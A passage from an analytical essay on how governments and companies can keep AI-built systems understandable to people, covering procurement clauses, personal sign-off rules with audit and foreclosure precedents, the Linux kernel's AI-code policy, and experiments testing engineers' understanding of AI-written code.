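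M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, for example by requiring the vendor to share knowledge and make data and models portable. An agency that knows how its system works can more easily replace the supplier, which gives it a practical reason to pay for some legibility.

The third memorandum, M-26-04, is the most specific about documents. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a large language model:

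- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the memorandum's principles.

Those principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so making AI systems easier to understand is at most a side effect. The cards often include "summaries of the training process", which could be as vague as "industry-standard deduplication". An agency may ask for more, such as what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, but it should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data.

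The memorandum's enforcement terms are stronger. It says agencies should describe the requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The wording also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid. However, a vague card contains few statements that could be lies. Hickok (2026) also criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

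OMB memorandum M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the government's size as a buyer can shape the products everyone gets, but that the memorandum has several exemptions, including models under free open-source licenses and AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration.

### How the GSA clause softened

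The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, went further than the memoranda. It would have required suppliers to provide, on request, existing documentation of the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft in June and a final clause on September 28, which took effect on October 19.

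| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchases covered** | Any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| **Human oversight and traceability** | "A means" to carry them out | "Commercially reasonable means" to carry them out |
| **Record of the system's steps** | Summary with decision points, sources and the reason for sending a request to a particular model | Summary of whatever steps the system records |
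| **Cost of removing a system after a breach** | Supplier pays reasonable costs if it broke the principles on truth and neutrality | Supplier's liability has a cap |

The June draft already let suppliers withhold trade secrets from their documentation and gave them a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The final clause excludes logs and metadata from the outputs that count as government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

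Traceability is the ability to follow an output or design choice through records to its origin, but the final clause covers only outputs. The supplier must make its summary of steps available through the user interface, if there is one, and through a programming interface with an audit trail. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* points out that the clause requires no explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An official could therefore see from the summary that the assistant looked up a tax rule before writing a reply in poor Welsh, but not that the developer had discarded 38% of its Welsh training pages.

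The government can still run its own automated tests and suspend use of the system at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It could test the assistant in Welsh every month and catch the weakness even if the supplier didn't know about it, but finding the cause would take an engineer.

An AI model's engineers may work for a company that has no contract with the government. Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or a firm that builds the developer's model into its own product. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that these contractors can be responsible for a model they don't control and may depend on its developer for the disclosures they owe. Contractors must pass many of the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports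 that contractors can demonstrate compliance partly through attestations, which are the subcontractors' own statements that they meet the terms. The agency may then be relying on a signed statement from a firm that it has no contract with and can't question directly.

### Model clauses and public records in Europe

The European Commission offers public bodies standard contract terms for buying AI. Its *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) follow the AI Act's product requirements, including technical documentation and logging. They require the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the buyer to reasonably understand how it works, and to help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. A lighter version for systems that are not high-risk also covers documentation, instructions and logs, according to Digital Policy Alert's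 *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

These terms come closer to human legibility than the GSA clause because they make the buyer's understanding part of what the supplier promises. But public bodies don't have to use them, as IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* explains, and the Commission describes the text as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. A buyer also has to turn "reasonably understand" into something it can test. The March 2025 update came with a commentary (Inside Privacy, *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*), but Sanchez-Graells found in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that it did little to explain how to apply the clauses or fit them into the rest of a contract.

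The UK puts the duty to disclose on the public body that uses the system. The body describes its algorithmic tool on a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, including what the tool does, how it works, who supplied it and how people review its decisions. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions that affect people. By January 2025, government bodies had published only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

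The low number doesn't show how many departments were in breach, because nobody outside government knew how many tools the standard covered. New York City had the same difficulty finding employers that disclosed nothing. The UK standard also carries no fine, so a department that publishes late risks little beyond criticism from a committee. If its contract didn't require the supplier to provide the information, the department may have nothing useful to publish.

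### The Pentagon's promise to understand its AI

In February 2020, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and for auditable methods, data sources and design documentation.

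Of the American texts, this is the only one that calls for people to understand how a system was built. The 0.83 threshold would fall under "development processes". But a principle binds a supplier only if an official writes it into the contract, and the text doesn't specify who counts as relevant or how much understanding is appropriate.

The department doesn't appear to have formally repealed the traceable principle, but its current standing is uncertain. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, exempts national security systems but advises agencies buying them to consult existing guidance, including the department's 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that emphasized speed and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. The department's leaders are now pressing suppliers for fewer restrictions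 on use rather than better explanations.

### The Ada mandate

The same department once used its buying power to make software easier to read. In the 1970s, its contractors were writing software in at least 450 programming languages and dialects. Some had few users outside a single weapons program, which made the software expensive to maintain after the original programmers left. The department held a competition to design a common language, and a French team led by Jean Ichbiah won in 1979 with the language the department named Ada.

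The Ada reference manual states that "emphasis was placed on program readability over ease of writing". Programmers do some extra typing so that a stranger can follow the code years later. They have to declare what kind of value each variable holds, and they can state its permitted range. For example, the code for removing duplicates could declare that a similarity score is a number between 0 and 1. Anyone reading the code would see this range, and the program would report an error if the score ever came out as 7.

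The US Department of Defense began requiring the programming language Ada for important new military systems in 1984 and extended the requirement in 1987. Congress then wrote it into law. From June 1991, all the department's software had to be written in Ada "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The requirement was easy to verify because an inspector could see which language a program used. The department also tested compilers, which turn code into a working program, before letting contractors use them.

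The exceptions were harder to control. The military services could grant waivers case by case, contractors could use ordinary commercial software, and the term "cost effective" was open to interpretation. A manager with a tight deadline had good reason to ask for a waiver, since the savings from readable code would come years later and go to someone else's budget. Even so, the rule had an effect. In a 1995 survey, the Institute for Defense Analyses counted 37 general-purpose languages in use at the department and found that Ada was the most common in weapons systems.

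By then the department had become a much smaller part of the software market, buying far less than businesses and consumers, and universities were teaching C and C++. Contractors had trouble finding Ada programmers and could reuse less of their code in commercial products. Tools also cost more because fewer programmers shared the upkeep. If a compiler costs $10 million a year to maintain, that comes to $2,000 per programmer with 5,000 users, but only $20 with 500,000.

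The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the policy. The council's report, *Ada and Beyond* (1997), found that Ada still had advantages for custom military software that needed to be highly reliable. It recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting systems and dropping it where commercial software dominated. It also said the department should drop the requirement altogether unless it spent about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support.

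In April 1997 Emmett Paige Jr., the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, ended the Ada mandate for all systems, including those where the council had wanted to keep it. Program managers could then choose a language based on a system's long-term costs and risks. Ada survived in some aircraft and rail systems, but the department lost much of its influence over what programmers learned. Lockheed Martin had written most of the F-22 fighter's software in Ada, but used C and C++ for much of the F-35's.

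The council thought readable code was worth its cost for some systems, and the end of the mandate doesn't show otherwise. But the department had chosen a requirement that depended on an industry of toolmakers and trained programmers, and its own purchases could no longer support that industry. As the department's share of the market shrank, complying became more expensive and suppliers had less to lose by going elsewhere.

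A government buying from frontier developers starts with a small share of the market, like the Pentagon's at the end. A requirement for legible training pipelines might still be easier to sustain in one respect, because AI agents can write in an unpopular language or record format without years of training, though people would have to learn enough to read the result.

### Ingredient lists for software

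A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. After Russian hackers used an update from the software company SolarWinds to break into federal agencies, President Biden ordered the government in 2021 to develop requirements for such lists and for secure software development. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a buyer with these lists can quickly find which of its programs contain it. The list doesn't show why the supplier chose a component or what the supplier's own code does.

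OMB then required federal agencies to collect a signed statement that a supplier followed certain secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for a bill of materials. The official form appeared in March 2024, with deadlines of June 8 for critical software and September 8 for other software, according to PublicNow (2024). An executive signed the statement for the company, but in most cases nobody outside the company had to check it.

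Biden tried to fix this in January 2025 by ordering suppliers to submit supporting evidence that the government could check. The Trump administration dropped that plan in June. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the attestation requirement, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides whether to ask for the form or a bill of materials.

A supplier may therefore face a strict requirement at one agency and none at the next, so it has less reason to build the records into its normal work. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will instead require makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to keep a bill of materials, whether or not they sell to governments.

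### What a government can demand from a supplier it needs

GSA weakened the clause between March and September, which shows that suppliers can change the terms before anyone signs a contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June revisions but asked GSA to narrow the clause further, phase it in and reduce the cost of complying. Some of the changes to the March draft were reasonable, such as those to its ban on every AI component made or controlled by a foreign entity. The draft's requirement to document a system's logic is harder to dismiss as a drafting mistake.

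Direct payments give the government limited leverage over large AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if paid in a single year, the full $200 million would be only 1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year of access for $1. At that price an agency can't pressure a developer by withholding payment, although the developer may still fear losing future contracts and the prestige of serving the government.

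Dependence on a supplier also makes penalties less credible. Suppose an agency would need six months and $40 million to move its work to another model. If nobody can explain a threshold the current model uses, but the agency expects the resulting errors to cost only $1 million, it won't suspend the model, and the supplier knows this. The agency is in a stronger position if it has kept its data portable and has a second supplier ready, or if it makes its demands while several developers are still bidding.

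Governments have powers that ordinary customers lack. In early 2026 the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

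GSA wanted something similar in civilian contracts. Its March draft prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The June draft kept a "no refusals" requirement, according to Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026), which compares the resulting tension to the dispute with Anthropic.

So the government was willing to put heavy pressure on a developer it used, but that pressure was about how it could use the model. It could apply similar pressure to get an explanation of how the model was built, though a developer might again go to court rather than comply. For many legibility terms, it would be simpler to pay. Two days of questioning a year would take little of the engineers' time, and an agency could cover the cost in the contract price. It would be harder to pay a developer to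 delay every change to its pipeline until an engineer understood it, because the delays would also make it harder for the developer to compete for all its other customers.

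## Sign-off by a named person

When software companies attested to US agencies that they followed secure practices, an executive signed for the company. In a stricter kind of sign-off, a named person formally states that a system or document meets a requirement, and personally faces a penalty if the statement is false. The hope is that someone with a career or savings at stake will refuse to sign what they don't understand, and will make the company give them the time and tools to understand it.

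### How a signature could buy understanding

Suppose a developer can't use its new stage for removing duplicates until a named engineer signs a statement that she knows why it works as it does. She searches the agent's transcript, finds no reason for the 0.83 threshold, and asks for a day of computing to rerun the stage with other values. Her manager would normally refuse, but agrees because the stage can't be used without her signature, and a day of computing costs less than leaving it unused. She runs the tests and finds out how many Welsh pages the stage throws away.

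The company has taken on part of the legibility tax, and no regulator had to decide in advance what a good explanation looks like. The engineer knows better than any inspector whether she understands the code. She also can't treat a penalty as a business expense, as a large company might.

Whether the person signing off refuses to approve a change she doesn't understand depends on what refusing would cost her. Suppose 5% of such changes hide a serious fault, each fault has a 10% chance of being traced to her signature, and she would lose $200,000 if it were. Signing one of these changes then costs her $1,000 on average. If refusing would cost her $3,000 in lost bonus, she is better off signing. A legislature could make refusing the better choice by more than tripling the penalty, but protecting her bonus would be simpler and less likely to scare people out of the job.

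### What the signer needs

Personal liability is therefore not enough on its own. The signer also needs a protected right to refuse and enough competence to know when to use it. An engineer who has never worked on training data might accept a fluent but false reason for the threshold.

She also needs access to evidence, which at this stage means the old and new code, the results of all forty trials, and computing time to run her own. The number of changes she signs needs a limit too. If a change takes half an hour to understand and she has six hours a day for this, she can honestly sign for 12 a day, and a company that sends her 200 has decided that she won't read most of them.

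A law that only makes the signer liable mainly provides someone to blame. An engineer who signed would be liable for a system she had no power to stop, while the manager who set the deadline would be less likely to be blamed than before. Experienced engineers would avoid the job, and the company might give it to someone too junior to refuse.

### Auditors who sign their names

Financial auditing offers some evidence on whether naming people changes their work. In Britain, the engagement partner, who leads an accounting firm's audit of a company's accounts, has had to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

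Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year of the British rule. Abnormal accruals fell. Accruals are the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating results. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, another possible sign of manipulation, and their reported earnings became more informative. Auditors issued qualified reports, which record a reservation about the accounts, more often, and audit fees rose.

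The increase in qualified reports matches the theory's prediction most closely of these results, because a partner who qualifies a report is declining to approve the accounts in full. A passage from the study, reproduced in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggests that accountable partners may have their teams do more work, which would also fit the higher fees. The rule took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li tried to allow for this by comparing British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries, and the results still generally suggested better audits.

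By contrast, Blay and colleagues (2014) detected no substantial difference in audit quality after Dutch partners had to sign. Their paper, *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, compared Dutch audits from before and after the requirement, both with each other and with British audits from a period when Britain introduced no such requirement.

### Auditors named on a form

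In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, suggested a weaker version, a signature requirement for audit partners. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable, much as chief executives and finance chiefs do when they certify accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The big accounting firms replied that partners already took their responsibility seriously, and that more personal liability would make audits more expensive.

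After six years of argument, the board settled for making the firm name the partner on a separate form, Form AP. The requirement took effect on January 31, 2017, and the firm can file the form up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing with the securities regulator. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared audits of the same companies in the year before the rule and the first year under it. The sample ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. In this simple comparison, accruals and the predicted risk of misstated accounts fell, but auditors appeared to give more wrong opinions on companies' internal controls, and fees rose.

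Some of those changes might have happened without the rule, so the researchers subtracted the changes at companies the rule should not have affected. One comparison group consisted of large companies that had already named their audit partner in published material from their annual meetings. Another consisted of companies that had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect. For example, if accruals fell by 5% at newly affected companies and by 4% in the comparison group, the rule could account for only one percentage point of the drop.

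After this subtraction, eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recognized bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly relative to the other group.

*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the same first year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the study compared one year with the next, which can't separate the rule's effects from trends already under way. Their own design is more convincing on this point.

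Too small a sample seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between this null result and the British finding. When Cunningham and colleagues used companies that had already named their partners as the comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014. Carcello and Li's estimate for Britain was −0.041, well outside that range.

*What's in a Name?* offers two possible reasons. The first is that American partners already faced professional sanctions and private lawsuits, so naming them may have added little pressure. Britain doesn't allow class actions, so a signature could probably add more pressure there. The second is that Form AP didn't require partners to sign personally and spared them much of the extra legal risk. We can't tell from the study which reason was more important. The Dutch result suggests that signing isn't enough by itself,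 since Dutch partners did sign.

Better audits may have appeared later. The study covered only the first year, and companies took more than two years on average to announce that they had misstated their accounts. Even in that year, accruals improved at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, though other measures of quality didn't consistently show an improvement.

Naming people can also make them too cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors became more likely to warn that a company might not survive, but false alarms also increased. An engineer who fears blame might likewise reject a sound change to the pipeline.

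Investors seem to have paid little attention to the forms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) cites research that found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared on the PCAOB's website. A public register of engineers who approved AI systems might get as little notice, unless customers or regulators could use the names.

### The foreclosure affidavits

In 2010, the public learned that employees of American mortgage companies had been signing sworn statements without checking most of the facts in them. The companies used these affidavits to persuade courts to let them foreclose on people's homes. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes the practice as having a small number of people sign a large number of affidavits and other legal documents.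 It names GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the companies whose employees had to testify about it.

The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who ran the document team at GMAC Mortgage. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), taken for a Florida case, he testified that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month, a figure he called "just an estimate". In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), for a case in Maine, he put the number at 6,000 to 8,000. These totals included property deeds and transfers of mortgages as well as affidavits.

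| Documents a month | Time for each, in a 160-hour month |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 96 seconds |
| 8,000 | 72 seconds |
| 10,000 | 58 seconds |

Stephan also testified that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit supporting a request for judgment without a trial. At five minutes each, he could have signed at most 1,920 in 160 hours. His estimate can be right only if such affidavits were a minority of the documents.

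ABA Journal reported that he admitted never reading the paperwork, which goes further than his Maine testimony. In Maine, he said he checked the borrower's name and compared the amounts owed with the company's computer records. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. When the homeowner's lawyer pressed him, he agreed that he didn't know whether the rest of an affidavit was true.

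GMAC gave Stephan little of what a signer needs. Another team leader trained him for three days, with no written materials. In his affidavit in the Maine case, he stated that he had the loan records under his "custody and control", but he could only look them up on a computer, and he didn't know how the company kept the payment data accurate. His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company procedure. He had about a minute per document, and better motivation would not have given him more time.

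He knew judges relied on the affidavits, but the prospect of lying to a court wasn't enough to slow him down. That prospect may have seemed remote until a lawyer asked how he worked. GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, then halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal.

The signature failed as a check on the documents, but it gave the homeowner's lawyer someone specific to question. The Maine deposition took 95 minutes, including breaks. A regulator could question an engineer who signs off on AI systems in the same way, asking how many she signed off on last month and what she did before signing each time. Doing this on a schedule would be better than waiting for a lawsuit.

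### The Linux rule for AI-written code

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, require personal sign-off for code written with AI. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each proposed change. The kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this line. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add the line themselves and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

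The sign-off line on a patch certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which covers the right to contribute the code under its license. A contributor could sign it truthfully without having read or understood the code. The separate duty to review comes closer to ensuring that someone understands the code, but it depends on other developers asking questions. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to put the rule in writing, did not commit to enforcing it.

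Contributors also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line, which at first identified the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models advertised their makers and added little useful information. The shorter line makes sense if the person who signs is fully responsible. But if a model turned out to make a particular kind of error, no one could use the line to find other patches it had helped with.

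Brauner's own patch added only two lines and removed six, yet it carried three reviewers' names and two sign-offs. Few companies could give that much human attention to every change an agent makes.

The kernel's rule can be compared with the American audit rule and GMAC's practice:

| | US audit partner | GMAC signer | Linux contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Leads the audit team | Three days of training | Other developers can judge the patch |
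| **Right to refuse** | Can qualify the audit opinion | None mentioned in the Maine testimony | Can decide not to submit |
| **Evidence** | The team's audit work | Loan records on a screen | The code, plus whatever the contributor asked the AI tool to explain |
| **Personal liability** | Sanctions and lawsuits | A sworn statement to a court | "Full responsibility", but no penalty among the listed duties |
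| **Limit on volume** | None in the naming rule | None evident at up to 10,000 a month | None among the listed duties |

None of them appears to limit how much one person can sign for. That limit may be the most important part for AI-written code, because agents produce changes so quickly.

### What an engineer could truthfully sign

A developer that merged 30,000 changes a day, roughly Anthropic's rate in September, would need 2,500 engineers to sign for them if each signed for 12 a day. A more practical rule would have one engineer sign for each stage of the pipeline before a new model's training begins. If there were 50 stages and each took three days to study, this would take 150 working days per model. A frontier developer could afford that, although the work might delay training unless several engineers worked in parallel.

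For the duplicates stage, the engineer could not truthfully sign "I know why 0.83 is the right threshold" if the agent had simply kept the value with the best score. She could sign a more limited statement:

> I have read this stage and can explain each step. I reran it at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90 and recorded what it removed in each language. The agent chose 0.83 because that threshold scored best on our benchmark, and we know of no other reason for the choice.

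That statement is useful because the next engineer can learn from it what the company knows and doesn't know, and an outsider could test it. But if the law punishes only false statements, "we know of no other reason" is always safe to sign, so the rule has to specify when that answer is acceptable. For example, the rule might allow a company to use an unexplained threshold for removing duplicates, but not for triggering a safety monitor's alarm.

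Companies will probably prefer to have someone sign for the process, such as a manager who states that two reviewers approved every change and that all the automated checks passed. In the foreclosure cases, Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee, similarly testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. With AI-written code, the staff may themselves be relying on an agent's explanation that nobody has tested.

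A manager can honestly sign a statement that a process was followed if it says plainly that it covers only the process. The statement isn't an honest substitute for understanding when the process would look the same whether or not anybody understood the code. For example, two reviewers can approve a change after skimming it, and the manager's statement would still be true.

The manager could make a stronger statement by measuring what the process achieves. Suppose agents made 1,000 changes in a month. The manager picks 60 at random and gives each to an engineer who hasn't seen it. The engineers can explain 57 of them and predict their effects. The manager can then truthfully sign a statement that engineers could probably explain between 86% and 99% of the month's changes. At two hours per change, checking the sample takes 120 hours, compared with 2,000 for all 1,000 changes. A regulator could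 check the claim by drawing another sample.

An average like this would be a reasonable basis for signing off on routine code. It would be a much weaker basis for the duplicates stage, which might not be in the sample and could affect every model the company trains afterward. For a stage like that, a named engineer should have to understand the code itself, and her signature should expire when an agent rewrites it.

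She also needs to know that a refusal will reach someone who can act on it. If her manager can ask a more obliging colleague to sign instead, the signature may come from someone who understands the stage less well. The rule could require the company to keep every refusal on file and show it to the executive who approves the model's release. That executive would then have to sign as well.

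## Testing whether people understand an AI-produced system

An engineer can honestly sign that she understands the duplicates stage and still be wrong, because people overrate how well they understand the things they use. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each one worked, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same illusion in experts.

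*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. An engineer who runs the duplicates stage every week could easily make that mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

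Self-ratings of understanding still provide some information. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked programmers to rate their understanding of code and then find errors in it. Programmers took about 20% less time per error found for each extra point they gave themselves on a five-point scale. But they gained nothing by exaggerating, whereas an engineer has a reason to exaggerate if her team can't start training until she says she understands the system. A regulator therefore needs to see her complete a task that requires understanding the system.

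### Four tests

In a prediction test, the examiner shows the engineer cases that the stage hasn't processed and asks what it will do with them. For example, she might say which of 20 pairs of web pages the stage will treat as copies. The examiner then runs the stage and compares its output with her answers. A good score shows that she can anticipate the stage's behavior, though she may have learned the pattern from old output without knowing the reason for it. If the stage keeps both pages in 90% of the test pairs, an engineer who always answers "keep" scores 90%, so the examiner should use equal numbers of each outcome and favor close calls.

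Questioning tests whether an engineer knows the reasons behind a system's design. The examiner asks why the team made a particular design choice and what else they tried, then bases the next question on the engineer's answer. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, graded answers to a written question of this kind from 0 to 3, with 2 for an answer that gets the main point but misses a detail. Two graders working separately gave very similar scores. An engineer can prepare by memorizing a rationale that an AI wrote, so the examiner should ask what else would be true if the rationale were correct. For example, if the engineer says that a similarity score of 0.83 separates copies from pages that only share a template, the examiner can have her score 50 pairs of pages that share only a template and check whether they fall below 0.83.

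The third test is to make a specified change without AI help, such as giving languages with few web pages their own threshold. This shows whether she could repair the stage if the AI were unavailable or kept getting it wrong. The result also depends on how well the agent organized the code, which is reasonable because well-organized code is easier for people to change. The obvious way to cheat is to use AI. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed no cheating.

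In a planted-fault test, the examiner alters a copy of the stage and asks the engineer to find the alterations. Oertel and colleagues used small changes that still let a program run, such as shifting a number by one or turning a plus into a minus. The test measures whether she can distinguish what the code should do from what it does. She could cheat by comparing the copy with the stored original or by reporting every suspicious line, so the examiner must withhold the original and count false alarms. Memory can also help her find faults. Participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in programs they had written themselves, compared with 34% in programs made with AI.

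### Predicting a system and catching its mistakes

These tests measure different abilities, and a design that helps with one can hurt another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model used two facts about each apartment for some people and eight for others. Some could see how the model weighted each fact, while others saw only its estimate. Everyone received the same estimates.

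People who saw the simple model with its workings were best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, people who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its large errors on two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had been distracting. When they added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

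The participants were members of the public looking at a price formula, so the result may not carry over to engineers reading code. The result is still a good reason not to let a firm replace a fault-finding test with an easier prediction test. People also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. An engineer could similarly write down what she expects a stage to do before opening the agent's explanation.

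### What a score on planted faults proves

Suppose an engineer misses a share m of all faults. Her chance of finding every one of n planted faults is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 9.5% and n is 30, this comes to 5%. So when an engineer finds all 30, we can be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about 10% of such faults. Showing that she misses fewer than 1% takes 299 faults with none missed, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If she misses even one, the examiner needs many more:

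| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed if she misses none | Faults needed if she misses one | Hours with no misses, at 20 minutes a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 10 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 100 |

Competent people would rarely achieve a perfect score. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants missed 11.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves that day. Someone with that miss rate would find all 30 faults only about 3% of the time. For code that participants had produced with AI, the miss rate was 20%, which gives a 1 in 800 chance of a perfect score. An engineer with an afternoon and the freedom to run the code should do better than these participants, who could only read it, but the pass mark should still allow some misses.

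The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are a fair sample of the faults that matter. An engineer might spot every reversed condition but never notice when a rule harms one language. If the examiner plants only reversed conditions, the engineer will get a perfect score and still miss the next rule that harms Welsh.

So it matters who plants the faults. The team would know which ones its engineers can find. An AI could easily plant thousands, but they might resemble the mistakes that AI tools already catch. I'd start by putting the company's own past faults back into the current code, and have an outsider choose which ones to use. Those faults are at least real, though they don't include any that nobody has discovered yet.

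The examiner should also plant design faults, like the one in the duplicates stage, where the code has no errors but the 0.83 threshold it applies works badly for Welsh. An examiner could imitate this by choosing a threshold that works well in English but removes most pages in another language, then asking the engineer to find out what is wrong with the output.

### What experiments have found about AI-written code

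Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks.

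Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

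That study tested whether people learned a new tool. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a legibility test by asking 54 computer science students about programs they had just made. The students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly, while the other had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets.

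| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users did little better than chance at recognizing their own code. For legibility, this is less worrying than the gap between the two groups on questions about the code's purpose, because an engineer can look up what her code says. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is the test closest to human legibility, but Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy.

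The students also had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent and chatbot groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent users started with better programs but understood them less. A company could therefore pass a change test partly because its agents write tidy code. Agent users who approved edits file by file understood their programs better than those who accepted edits automatically, but still scored below the chatbot group's average.

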